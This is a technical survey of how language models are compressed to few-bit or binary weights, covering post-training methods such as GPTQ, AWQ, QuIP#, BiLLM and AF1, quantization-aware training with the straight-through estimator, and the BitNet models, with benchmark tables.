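In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1-bit weights and 1-bit activations, and training stayed stable up to their largest size, 800 million weights. However, they estimate that a fully binary model predicts text only about as well as a full-precision model with 2% as many weights. To match a full-precision model, it would need 50 times as many weights, which would take up about three times as much memory even at one bit each. A model with 4-bit weights and activations predicts about as well as a full-precision model with 70% as many weights. Their models with low-bit weights and full-precision activations did far better than the fully binary ones, and 1-bit weights were competitive with 3-bit weights at the same file size. Binarizing the activations therefore seems to cause most of the fully binary models' loss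 in quality.

Smaller transformers that classify text instead of writing it can also be binary throughout. Their attention mechanism produces probabilities, which are never negative, so a sign bit would record +1 for all of them. *BWTA* (2026) therefore rounds these values to 0 or 1.

For finished models compressed without retraining, the limit currently lies between six and four bits. Zhao, Xu and Yang (2026), in *BWLA*, rotate a model so that its weights gather around two values, which suits binary rounding, and its outliers shrink. They then test it with different activations. The averages here cover the same five tests, on which guessing would score 35%:

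| Qwen3-14B | Average |
|---|---|
| Original model | 75.0% |
| 1-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 62.7% |
| 1-bit weights, 6-bit activations | 60.1% |
| 1-bit weights, 4-bit activations | 47.1% |

The larger Qwen3-32B drops only from 68.3% to 67.2% when activations go from 16 bits to 6. Older methods fail much sooner as activation precision falls. BiLLM, which was not designed for low-bit activations, sees its perplexity on the same model rise from 13 to 485.

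Four-bit activations barely reduce a model's accuracy if it was trained with them, but reduce it a great deal if they are introduced only after training. No one has yet shown a capable language model with one-bit activations.

### Why most shipped models stop at the weights

Someone running a model alone has little reason to want binary activations. The 68 million weights of the large Qwen-2.5-7B matrix take up 8.5 MB at one bit each, and its 3,584 input activations take up 7 KB at 16 bits. Reducing the activations to one bit would cut the data for that step by less than 0.1%. The energy savings would also be small. Courbariaux and colleagues cite figures of 20 to 40 picojoules for fetching a single bit from main memory and 0.4 picojoules for a 16-bit addition.

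Most binary models therefore keep 16-bit activations, and the BitNet family mostly uses 8-bit ones. Developers get nearly all the memory savings this way and avoid the outlier problem.

The exception is the KV cache, which consists of activations and can outgrow the weights. It can be rounded with little loss of accuracy. A 3-bit cache lowers the score of the 7B BitNet v2 with 4-bit activations from 58.3% to 57.7%. For Llama 3 8B at 128K tokens, rounding to 3 bits would shrink the cache from 17.2 GB to about 3.2 GB. Both BitNet versions keep the first token's entries at higher precision because the outliers are there.

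Low-bit activations would help most in prefill, where arithmetic is the limit. If the activations have 16 bits, software usually expands the 1-bit weights to 16 bits before multiplying, so reading in a long document takes about as long as with the original model. GPUs can multiply much faster if both numbers have 4 bits. Panferov and colleagues measured prefill 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast for their 800-million-weight model on a gaming GPU, and individual layers of the size found in a 7B model ran 2.3 to 3.9 times as fast. *BitPrefill* (2026) uses the same 4-bit units for ternary models. A company that serves many users at once would gain in decoding too, because it shares each fetch of the weights among those users.

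Special-purpose chips could gain more. On the programmable chips Courbariaux and colleagues considered, a 32-bit multiplier takes up about 200 of the chip's basic blocks, while an XNOR gate takes up one. *DBNN* (2026) describes such a circuit for sorting nerve signals, with 256 binary inputs per layer and almost no multi-bit arithmetic.

For language models, the hardware is much less developed. In *Implementation and Evaluation of BitNet Inference on a CGLA by Signed-Int4 Instructions*, Ando and Nakashima (2026) adapted a programmable chip to BitNet's ternary weights and 8-bit activations. Each weight occupies a 4-bit slot, and each activation is split in two to fit. The system generated 2.5 tokens per second, with most of the work still running on the ordinary processor beside the chip. Song and colleagues describe the speed gains from software alone as marginal. They expect substantial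 gains only from dedicated chips, which are still mostly at the research stage.

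## Compressing a finished model without retraining it

Most low-bit models that people run on their own machines began as ordinary 16-bit models whose weights were later rounded, often by someone with no connection to the developer. Rounding methods differ mainly in how they limit the damage it causes.

### Rounding to the nearest value

The simplest method moves each weight to the closest permitted value. If the largest weight sets the scale, the gap between neighbouring values at n bits is

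step = max|w| ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

Removing one bit doubles the step and roughly quadruples the squared error. In a row of 4,096 weights that follow a bell curve, the largest is usually about 3.7 standard deviations from zero. The squared error is then about 2% of the sum of the squared weights at four bits, 7% at three and 29% at two. At two bits, nearly two thirds of the weights round to zero.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. The paper also introduces the method called GPTQ, which is described below.

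| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit, nearest | 4-bit, GPTQ | 3-bit, nearest | 3-bit, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.65 | 37.28 | 31.12 | 1,300 | 53.85 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 11.32 | 10.31 | 3,400 | 11.61 |
| OPT-175B | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 7,300 | 8.68 |

Rounding each weight to the nearest four-bit value makes the 175-billion-weight model predict text worse than the 16-bit model with 13 billion weights, and rounding to three bits makes it useless.

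### GPTQ: letting later weights correct earlier ones

Nearest rounding keeps each weight close to its original value, but what matters is whether the layer's output stays close. GPTQ runs a small sample of text through the model, records the activations X that enter each layer, and looks for low-bit weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

Suppose a row has two weights, both 0.4, and the only permitted values are 0 and 1. Rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value gives 0 for both, so the output is always 0. Suppose also that the two inputs tend to rise and fall together, so that each has an average square of 1 and their product averages 0.9. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0 and compensates by adding 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the second, which becomes 0.76 and rounds to 1. The new weights, 0 and 1, are further from the originals than 0 and 0, but the average squared error of the output falls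 from 0.61 to 0.09.

For a full row, the software needs to know how every pair of inputs varies together. The matrix H = 2XXᵀ, called the Hessian, records this "second-order" information. After rounding weight q to ŵ_q, GPTQ changes the weights that it has not yet rounded by

δ = −(w_q − ŵ_q) ÷ [H⁻¹]_qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

It then moves to the next weight and repeats the process until none are left.

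The formula comes from an earlier method that picked the best weight to round next, separately for each row. This took about an hour for an image network with 25 million weights and would have been far too slow for a large language model. Frantar and colleagues found that the order hardly matters. GPTQ therefore rounds a whole column at a time, in the same order for every row, and updates H⁻¹ once per column instead of once per weight. It compresses the model one layer at a time, feeding each layer the output of the layers already compressed.

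Larger models degraded less in these tests, except for a 66-billion-weight OPT model in which many units were inactive. With a separate scale for every 32 weights, OPT-175B reached a perplexity of 8.94 at about 2.6 bits per weight.

Quantization degrades newer models more. *ARB-LLM* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3-bit GPTQ raises the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 5.47 to 6.44, but that of Llama 3 8B from 6.14 to 18.68. At two bits, Llama 3 8B's perplexity reaches 1,480.

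### AWQ: protecting the weights that meet large activations

AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, tries to prevent the most harmful errors instead of correcting them afterwards. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, rounded OPT-6.7B to three bits but left 1% of its channels at 16 bits. A channel here is the set of weights that multiply the same input. The result depended on how they chose the 1%:

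| Channels kept at 16 bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.54 |
| 1%, chosen at random | 24.23 |
| 1% with the largest weights | 22.37 |
| 1% with the largest activations | 11.39 |
| All (the original model) | 10.86 |

The weights that meet large activations therefore matter far more than the weights that are merely large.

Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit channels in one matrix makes the software awkward and slow, so AWQ gets nearly the same protection by rescaling. It multiplies the weights of an important channel by a number s before rounding and divides the matching activation by s. The two changes would cancel without rounding, but with it they usually shrink the error, because they in effect divide the channel's step size by s. For example, with a step of 0.4, a weight of 0.55 rounds to 0.4, an error of 0.15. If the weight is first doubled to 1.1, it rounds to 1.2, which counts as 0.6 once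 the activation is halved, an error of 0.05.

This works only while the enlarged weights stay below the largest weight in their group. Beyond that, the step grows for the whole group, which increases the rounding error in the other weights. On OPT-6.7B, doubling the important channels lowered perplexity to 11.92, but multiplying them by four gave 12.36. AWQ therefore tries a range of scaling strengths for each layer and keeps the one with the smallest output error. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ's corrections can fit the sample text too closely, whereas AWQ uses that text only to measure average activation sizes and choose the scaling.

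### Codebooks: rounding several weights together

GPTQ and AWQ store each weight as a separate small number. A codebook method replaces a group of weights with the nearest entry in a list of possible groups, and the file records only that entry's index. With k bits per weight and d weights in a group, the list can have 2ᵏᵈ entries, so a group of eight weights at two bits each allows 65,536 entries.

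Rounding eight weights separately, with four permitted values each, allows 65,536 combinations. Many of these have nearly all eight weights at an extreme, which almost never happens in practice. A codebook with the same number of entries can replace those combinations with more common ones.

A table of 65,536 entries is too big for the fastest memory on a GPU. QuIP#, a method from Cornell University (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024), stores only 256 entries and reconstructs the rest using the symmetry of the E8 lattice, the arrangement of points that packs equal spheres most densely in eight dimensions. It first spreads out unusually large weights with a Hadamard transformation, the rotation that BitNet v2 uses on activations. Its reported perplexities at two bits, without further training, are 8.22 for Llama 2 7B and 4.16 for Llama 2 70B. Li and colleagues report 5.47 and 3.32 for the original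 models and 52.22 and 8.18 for 2-bit GPTQ, although the two teams may have tested under different conditions.

AQLM, introduced in *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (2024), learns its codebooks from the model. It represents each group of weights as a sum of vectors, one from each of several codebooks. Two codebooks with 256 vectors each give 65,536 possible sums from 512 stored vectors. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) explains that AQLM optimises the vectors jointly rather than one after another. Tseng and colleagues, whose method competes with AQLM, consider it computationally demanding to decode.

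QTIP, a successor to QuIP#, can encode hundreds of weights as one sequence. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), both methods approach the theoretical limit for numbers that follow a bell curve. At R bits per weight, the lowest possible squared error is 1/4ᴿ of the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.4% at four bits, 6% at two and 25% at one. The simplest one-bit code, which stores each weight's sign and a shared scale, leaves about 36%. Even a perfect one-bit code would therefore remove less than a third of that error, assuming that every weight counts equally and the weights roughly follow a bell curve.

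### BiLLM and ARB-LLM: one bit for most weights, more for some

Large errors are unavoidable at one bit, so *BiLLM* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is designed to keep them away from the most important weights. It calculates each weight's importance from its size and the Hessian. The important weights cluster in certain columns, so BiLLM selects whole columns, typically about a tenth of them, and needs only one marker per column to record the selection.

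The selected columns get two binary layers. The first is the usual sign and scale, and the second binarizes the error that the first leaves behind:

w ≈ α₁b₁ + α₂b₂

For the eight example weights used earlier, the first layer has a scale of 0.5 and an error of 0.84. The leftovers are 0.3, −0.4, 0.2, −0.6, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.1. The second layer uses their mean absolute value, 0.275, as its scale, which reduces the error to 0.24.

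BiLLM divides the remaining weights into small and large ones and gives each group its own scale. In the example, the best split puts the four smallest weights at ±0.225 and the four largest at ±0.775, and the error is again 0.24. The errors match because each weight has the same four possible values either way. It takes two bits to record which one applies.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless give an average of about 1.08 bits per weight, which leaves out the extra bit they mention for marking small and large weights. They give the size of the binarized LLaMA-7B as 1.5 GB. Li and colleagues calculate 2.93 GB for the same method, or 2.19 GB if the markers are compressed, against 13.5 GB for the original model.

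ARB-LLM, Li and colleagues' method, improves on BiLLM's scales. Binarizing a row shifts its average, so the first version corrects the average, recalculates the best scale and signs, and repeats this up to 15 times. The better version drops the average and gives each column its own scale in addition to the row scales, because some columns have much larger weights than others. Without the markers, the perplexity of LLaMA-7B rises from 14 to nearly 11,000.

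Both papers compare their results with 2-bit GPTQ and win easily. That comparison takes the "1-bit" label at face value. With the bits that Zhao and colleagues counted in *All for 1-Bit*, the fairer comparison is with methods at two to three bits:

| Method | Bits per weight, approx. | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 5.47 | 3.32 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 3 | 6.44 | 3.88 |
| BiLLM | 2.9 | 32.31 | 13.32 |
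| ARB-LLM | 2.5 | 16.44 | 6.16 |
| GPTQ, 2-bit | 2 | 52.22 | 8.18 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 2 | 8.22 | 4.16 |

The QuIP# figures are from Tseng and colleagues, and the others are from Li and colleagues. Huang and colleagues measured a much better 8.41 for BiLLM on the 70B model. QuIP# takes up less space than either binary method and predicts text far better. BiLLM and ARB-LLM had little to offer someone who wants the best model for a given amount of memory.

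### *All for 1-Bit*: a product of two binary matrices

The method in *All for 1-Bit*, which its developers call AF1, needs no markers. It replaces each weight matrix with the product of two binary matrices, A and B, plus three lists of scales:

wᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢ bⱼ (m₁Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + m₂Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + mᵣAᵢᵣBᵣⱼ)

With a single binary matrix, a weight's size depends only on the scales of its row and column. In the product of two binary matrices, A and B, each weight is a sum of r positive and negative terms, so it can take many different sizes. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, A has 4,096 × r entries and B has r × 4,096. Setting r slightly below 2,048 leaves room for the scales and brings the total to one bit per weight. The weights can no longer vary independently, because their signs and sizes must both be encoded in that number of bits.

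AF1 also gives more bits, through a larger r, to the most sensitive layers. To find them, it degrades the layers one after another in many random orders and measures how much each step harms the model's predictions. For Llama 3 8B, this uneven allocation lowers perplexity from 35.8 to 22.2. Finally, a small amount of training adjusts only the scales, leaving the signs fixed, so that the compressed model's output probabilities resemble the original's.

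On Llama 2 7B, AF1 reaches a perplexity of 11.2 at one bit, better than ARB-LLM at 2.5. Zhao and colleagues also tested models tuned to follow instructions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, with bits counted over the compressed matrices and size over the whole model:

| Version | Bits per weight | Size | School maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
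| Original | 16 | 29.5 GB | 94.8% | 89.6% | 69.1% |
| HBLLM | 3.25 | 7.4 GB | 72.5% | 52.3% | 43.8% |
| BiLLM | 2.88 | 6.7 GB | 21.1% | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| ARB-LLM | 2.51 | 6.0 GB | 37.7% | 26.4% | 26.6% |
| AF1 | 1.00 | 2.9 GB | 64.7% | 49.8% | 38.6% |

AF1 is much better than the earlier binary methods, and it shrinks the file to a tenth of its original size. But the model loses almost a third of its score in school maths and over 40% in the other two tests. Llama 3.1 8B does worse, dropping from 83.2% to 44.8% in maths.

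Most of the accuracy loss occurs below 2.5 bits. Qwen3-14B averages 72.5% on seven easier tests before compression, 70.3% with AF1 at 2.5 bits, and 59.6% at one bit. Zhao and colleagues compare accuracy only with other binary methods, so their results do not show whether AF1 at 2.5 bits beats a good codebook.

Perplexity can understate these losses. At one bit, Gemma 3 12B's perplexity rises only from 25.2 to 27.1, while its average on the seven tests drops from 72.2% to 59.0%. At 2.5 bits, its perplexity is 15.9, much better than the original's, but it still scores slightly lower on the tests.

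### The mixed builds that people run with llama.cpp

Hobbyists who prepare models for llama.cpp also give some parts more bits than others, as in the "2-bit" build of Qwen3.6 27B that averages 2.8 bits per weight. They usually compress the large feed-forward matrices the most.

Khalil, Heilles and colleagues (2025), in *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs*, tested a cautious build of this kind. It stores Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, at 6.57 bits per weight, or about 25 GB, and runs on one gaming GPU with 32 GB of memory. It scored 83% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and between 70% and 90% on a 2025 mathematics competition, depending on how they sampled the answers. They conclude that quantization preserved the model's factual knowledge, but they compared it only with commercial cloud models. Because they never ran the 16-bit version, their scores can't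 show how much accuracy was lost.

Mixture-of-experts models gain most from uneven compression. In Mixtral 8×7B, which uses two of its eight experts for each token, the total and per-token weight counts imply that the experts hold about 96% of the weights. If the experts took 2.06 bits per weight and everything else took 6.57, the average would be 2.2 bits, and the model would shrink from 93 GB to 13 GB. The parts that process every token would keep most of their precision, and an error in one expert would affect only the tokens sent to it. People who compress very large models of this type therefore reduce the experts to one or two bits per weight. However, a short sample of text may barely use some experts, which leaves methods such as GPTQ with little data for compressing them.

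### What compression costs

Compressing a model takes a few hours at most in nearly all the published examples:

| Method | Model | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | OPT-175B | 4.2 hours | one 80 GB GPU |
| BiLLM | LLaMA-7B | 30–45 minutes | one 80 GB GPU |
| ARB-LLM | LLaMA-7B | 76 minutes | one 80 GB GPU |
| AF1 | Llama 2 7B | 5.9 GPU-hours | workstation GPUs |
| QuIP# | a 70B model | a few hours | eight GPUs |

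GPTQ can compress a model much larger than the GPU's memory because it loads only one block of layers at a time. Rounding a finished model also takes far less GPU time than training one. Frantar and colleagues estimate that training a model like GPT-3 takes tens to hundreds of GPU-years. Training a compressed model also takes far longer than rounding one. According to Li and colleagues, the binary training method OneBit took seven days on eight GPUs for LLaMA-7B, or about 1,340 GPU-hours.

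These methods need similarly little data. GPTQ and AF1 each use 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, about as much text as two novels, taken from public web collections. Neither requires the developer's training data or help. When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of passages from 32 to 512, the results hardly changed.

One person with a rented GPU can therefore compress most open-weight models in an afternoon, and everyone else can download the result. Frantar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their work makes very large models more accessible, "for better or for worse". Zhao and colleagues ask people who deploy AF1 models to monitor them and control access as they would for the originals, but nothing in the compressed file enforces that.

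## Training a model with low-bit weights

If a model is compressed after training, most of its weights cannot adapt to the rounding. Quantization-aware training lets them adapt, but it needs a way to make small adjustments to weights that can take only two or three values.

### The straight-through estimator

Ordinary training repeats the same step many thousands of times. The model processes some text, and the software measures how wrong its predictions were, a number called the loss. For every weight, it then works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This slope is the weight's gradient. The software moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

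w ← w − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, controls the size of the move.

Training by small updates fails if a weight can only be −0.5 or +0.5. A typical update is far too small to move the weight from one value to the other, so rounding would undo it. Rounding also makes the gradient useless for training. The rounded value stays the same when the number behind it changes slightly, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

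Quantization-aware training therefore keeps a high-precision copy of each weight, known as the latent or shadow weight. The model computes its predictions with the rounded version, Q(w), but the updates go to w. When the software computes gradients, it ignores the rounding. Bengio, Léonard and Courville described this trick, the straight-through estimator, in 2013. In the notation of Maskey and colleagues, the software replaces each weight with

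w + stopgrad(Q(w) − w)

When the model makes predictions, the two w's cancel and leave Q(w). When the software computes gradients, stopgrad makes it treat the bracket as a constant. The expression's slope with respect to w is then 1, so the gradient calculated for Q(w) passes to w unchanged.

Suppose a single binary weight has a fixed scale of 0.5 and an ideal value of −0.3. The loss is ½(Q(w) + 0.3)², so the gradient is Q(w) + 0.3. The learning rate is 0.1, and the latent weight starts at 0.21.

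| Step | Latent weight | Weight in use | Gradient | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | +0.5 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.13 | +0.5 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.05 | +0.5 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −0.03 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.01 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.02 |
| 6 | 0.01 | +0.5 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| 7 | −0.07 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.02 |

For three steps the model's predictions do not change, but the latent weight keeps falling. At step 4 it is below zero, and the weight in use flips to −0.5. This is lower than the ideal value, so the latent weight slowly rises and crosses zero again. From step 6 on, the weight in use repeats a five-step cycle, with one step at +0.5 and four at −0.5, for an average of −0.3.

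### Why it is biased, and why it works anyway

The method is biased because it calculates the gradient at one value and applies it at another. In step 1, it calculates the gradient at a weight of 0.5 but applies it to 0.21. Moving that number to 0.13 does not actually change the loss.

Low-bit training works because the latent weight adds up the gradients over many steps. Gradients that vary randomly between batches of text mostly cancel out, while those that consistently point the same way eventually move the weight across zero. This is an intuition rather than a proof, and Microsoft's BitNet team still lists why 1-bit training works at scale as an open question.

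The cycle in the example also shows why 1-bit training can be unstable. The weight can't settle at −0.3, and every flip changes it by 1.0, however small the update that caused it. When many weights in a layer flip at once, the layer's output can change abruptly. With more bits, neighbouring values are closer together, so the jumps are smaller.

In Maskey and colleagues' experiments, evenly spaced 1-bit weights often produced invalid numbers early in training. Subtracting the average weight before taking the signs reduced the problem. Their k-means format did not need this correction. They trained every model at 16 bits for the first 1,000 steps, because weights change too quickly at the start for rounding to be useful.

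Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) also faced slow learning in *BitNet*, because most small updates to the latent weights flip no signs. This is especially a problem at the start of training, when a model should improve fastest. They used a higher learning rate to compensate. BitNet remained stable at rates that made the 16-bit version diverge, perhaps because a large update changes a weight's sign only if it moves the latent weight across zero.

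BitNet adds a normalization step, SubLN, before each matrix. If a row has n weights of size β, the variance of its output is about nβ² times the average squared input, so the variance can drift as the weights change. SubLN keeps the inputs at a standard size. In a test on a smaller model, perplexity was 20.3 with SubLN, down from 22.1 with the usual arrangement.

### From BinaryConnect to BitNet b1.58

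BinaryConnect, which Courbariaux and colleagues introduced in 2015, trained image networks with binary weights while keeping a high-precision copy of each one, called the latent weight. It could choose each binary weight's sign at random, with odds that depended on the latent weight. It also clipped the latent weights, because a very large one would take a long time to change sign. XNOR-Net added a scaling factor for the binary weights a year later.

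BitNet brought the method to large language models in 2023. It replaces the large matrices with binary ones, rounds activations to 8 bits and keeps the embeddings at higher precision. Wang and colleagues trained versions with 125 million to 30 billion weights, along with 16-bit models on the same data. These are the results at 6.7 billion weights, on four tests where guessing would score 43.8%:

| Model | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Average |
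|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 16 bits | 16 | 15.2 | 57.8% |
| Rounded afterwards with GPTQ | 4 | 16.1 | 52.9% |
| Rounded afterwards with QuIP | 2 | 70.4 | 49.0% |
| BitNet | 1 | 17.1 | 55.9% |

The gap between BitNet and the 16-bit models narrowed as the models grew. But the training settings imply only about 10 billion training tokens, or about one token for every three weights in the 30-billion-weight model. Models trained this briefly are easier to compress than current ones.

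BitNet b1.58 followed in 2024, using the absmean rule to set ternary weights. Its models were trained on about 100 billion tokens, still far fewer than commercial models of the time used. Microsoft tested ternary training on much more text in its next release.

### BitNet b1.58 2B4T

Ma, Wang and colleagues trained a ternary model with about 2 billion weights from scratch on 4 trillion tokens, or 2,000 tokens per weight (*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, April 2025).

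The model is a transformer with SubLN and 8-bit activations. Its feed-forward part uses squared ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and squares positive ones, so many activations are exactly zero. The layers have no bias terms, the constants that many networks add after each multiplication.

The team began training with a high learning rate and cut it sharply about halfway through. In the second half, they used better data and switched off weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. They then trained the model on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. They did not use reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on to teach models to reason.

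Ma and colleagues compared it with open-weight models of similar size. The average covers 16 tests:

| Model | Memory | Energy (estimate) | Training tokens | Knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval+) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.0 GB | 0.258 J | 9T | 45.6 | 38.2 | 31.1 | 44.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.4 GB | 0.186 J | 2T | 39.9 | 31.2 | 37.2 | 43.7 |
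| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.6 GB | 0.347 J | 18T | 60.3 | 56.8 | 50.6 | 55.2 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 3.2 GB | 0.425 J | 11T | 49.2 | 45.1 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MiniCPM 2B | 4.8 GB | 0.649 J | 1.1T | 51.8 | 4.4 | 43.9 | 42.1 |
| BitNet 2B4T | 0.4 GB | 0.028 J | 4T | 53.2 | 58.4 | 38.4 | 54.2 |

BitNet nearly matches the best of the other models while using less than a sixth as much memory. It scores higher in school maths but much lower in general knowledge and programming. MiniCPM's score of 4.4 in school maths is probably due to a formatting failure, since it scored 14.8 on a harder maths test.

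The memory figures leave out the embeddings, which are large because the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. BitNet's 0.4 GB also corresponds to 1.58 bits per weight, but the team's GPU software uses 2 bits per weight, storing four in each byte, for a total of about 0.5 GB. The energy estimate covers only additions and multiplications, not fetching weights from memory.

Compressing Qwen2.5 1.5B to 4 bits reduces its size to 0.7 GB, but its average on a smaller set of tests falls from 55.7 to 52.2 with GPTQ and 51.2 with AWQ. BitNet, the ternary model, averages 55.0 on the same tests. For a given amount of memory, BitNet was the better choice in early 2025.

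Ma and colleagues did not train a 16-bit version of their model on the same data, so the comparison can't isolate how much performance is lost by using ternary weights at the same model size. OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-3B* gives a closer comparison for a 2026 family of ternary models. On 11 tests, the version with 8 billion weights averages 77.8%, against 81.3% for its full-precision counterpart. The smallest version, with half a billion weights, averages 52.0%, against 57.7% for its counterpart.

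### Switching to low bits partway through

A developer can also begin at 16 bits and use the resulting weights as the latent weights for a low-bit phase. Nielsen, Schneider-Kamp and Galke (2025), in *Continual Quantization-Aware Pre-Training*, trained a model with a billion weights for 10,000 steps, about 42 billion tokens, and switched to ternary weights at different points:

| Steps at 16 bits | Ternary steps | Final loss | Perplexity |
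|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 2.95 | 19.1 |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 3.12 | 22.6 |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 3.097 | 22.1 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 3.088 | 21.9 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 3.15 | 23.3 |

Every run that started in 16-bit and then switched to ternary weights did better than training with ternary weights throughout. The loss jumped at the switch, but in the run that switched earliest it recovered within about 100 steps.

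Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, looked for the best division more systematically. In 757 low-bit runs at Apple, the best share of low-bit training rose with the amount of training per byte of compressed model:

share = e^(−6.73 ÷ ln S), where S = tokens ÷ (weights × bits ÷ 8)

For a 1-bit model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, S is 15,000 and the best share is about 50%. This extrapolates from models of at most 2.2 billion weights. Earlier work had recommended a fixed 10%. Dremov and colleagues estimate that, at one bit, the best share could reach the same loss as the fixed 10% with as few as half the tokens.

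For Nielsen and colleagues' model, the formula gives a low-bit share of about 30% of training, but their best run used 80%. The learning rate may explain the difference. In Nielsen's runs it fell steadily, so a late switch left only small updates for the ternary phase. The Apple team raised it again at the start of the low-bit phase. Both teams found that a developer who controls the whole run should begin low-bit training well before the last tenth of it.

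### Starting from a finished model, or learning from one

Most people who want a low-bit model can only convert one that someone else has already trained. *Ternary Mamba* (2026) converted a 1.3-billion-weight model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, by training it on 102 million more tokens, which took four hours on one GPU. The model's average score on seven tests fell from 55.5% to 48.1%. Bi-Mamba, a binary model of the same size trained from scratch, scored 48.4% after 105 billion tokens and 5,780 GPU-hours. The four hours don't include the roughly 4,000 GPU-hours that someone else had already used to train the original model.

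A finished model can also serve as a teacher, a technique called distillation. In ordinary training, the model learns only which token came next in the text. In distillation, it learns to match the probability that the teacher gave to every token in the vocabulary:

loss = −Σ p_teacher × log p_student

In *FBI-LLM*, Ma, Sun and Shen (2024) trained binary models from random weights in this way, with Llama 2 7B as the teacher. The largest, with 7 billion weights, averaged 52.9% on seven tests after training on about 108 billion tokens. Llama 2 7B scored 66.7%, and BiLLM's compressed version of it scored 43.3%. The researchers saw no major difference between starting from random weights and from those of an already trained model.

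Developers who can start from an existing model's weights avoid most of the compute needed to train a low-bit model from scratch. FBI-LLM trained from scratch and took about 22,600 GPU-hours. OneBit took about 1,340, starting from the finished model and also using it as the teacher. OneBit's perplexity was slightly worse, at 9.7 on Llama 2 7B compared with 9.1 for FBI-LLM.

| Model | Starting point | Low-bit training tokens | GPU-hours |
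|---|---|---|---|
| FBI-LLM 7B | random weights, with a teacher | 108 billion | 22,600 |
| Bi-Mamba 1.3B | random weights | 105 billion | 5,780 |
| LBLLM 7B | finished model | 16 million | a few dozen |
| Ternary Mamba 1.3B | finished model | 102 million | 4 |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAT-Q*, use post-training quantization instead and make ternary models with only about a million tokens.

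Short conversions have not always given good results. A ternary version of Llama 3 8B, converted with 100 billion tokens, averaged 49.8% in the 2B4T team's tests, while the team's much smaller model, trained from scratch, scored 60.7%. *BitNet Distillation*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft, reports that a model simply fine-tuned for a single task with ternary weights performs worse than the full-precision version, and that the difference persists or widens as models grow. Adding SubLN, a period of general training and a teacher model closed most of the gap. This result may not hold for a general assistant.

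### Why low-bit training saves no compute

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, regardless of how many bits each weight has. BitNet 2B4T therefore took about 6 × 2 billion × 4 trillion = 4.8 × 10²² operations, about as many as a 16-bit model of the same size would need on the same data. Rounding the weights adds further work. OpenBMB measured 148 trillion operations per second per chip with ternary weights, compared with 155 trillion at full precision, a slowdown of about 5%. Dremov and colleagues expect this overhead to become negligible when each training step processes enough text.

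Training with low-bit weights does not reduce memory use either. The software has to store the latent weights, their gradients and the running averages that most training methods use, as well as the rounded copy of the weights.

Distillation also requires running the teacher, which takes about two operations per teacher weight per token. When the student is as large as the teacher, this increases the total number of operations by about a third. FBI-LLM's smallest model had 130 million weights and its teacher had 7 billion, so running the teacher took about 18 times as many operations as training the student.

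Some developers speed up training by doing the multiplications in 8-bit or even 4-bit formats. This is separate from training a model to have low-bit weights, since the model's final weights can still have 16 bits.

Someone with only a released model's small ternary file can run the model, but would have to build new latent weights before training it further in the same way. OpenBMB published a separate version of its 8-billion-weight ternary model, *BitCPM-CANN-8B-unquantized*, that still contains the latent weights, so that others can continue the training. Microsoft also published the latent weights of BitNet 2B4T.

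### The largest models so far

The largest model publicly documented as trained with 1-to-2-bit weights by December 2026 appears to be Maskey and colleagues' 1-bit model, which has about 31 billion weights. They built it to compare models with equal memory, and used 1-bit weights for all but the first 1,000 steps of training. The 30-billion-weight BitNet of 2023 is almost as large but had very little training. DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026) is a ternary mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion weights, of which about 1 billion process each token. Its file takes 5.31 GB, or about 2.1 bits per weight. Bonsai 27B does not count because it is a compressed Qwen model.

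Microsoft's team wrote in 2025 that it would train ternary models with 7 billion, 13 billion and more weights to find out whether they still match full-precision ones. *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report*, by Xu, Song and colleagues, describes a speech-recognition model with ternary weights that the team designed for ordinary processors in small devices.

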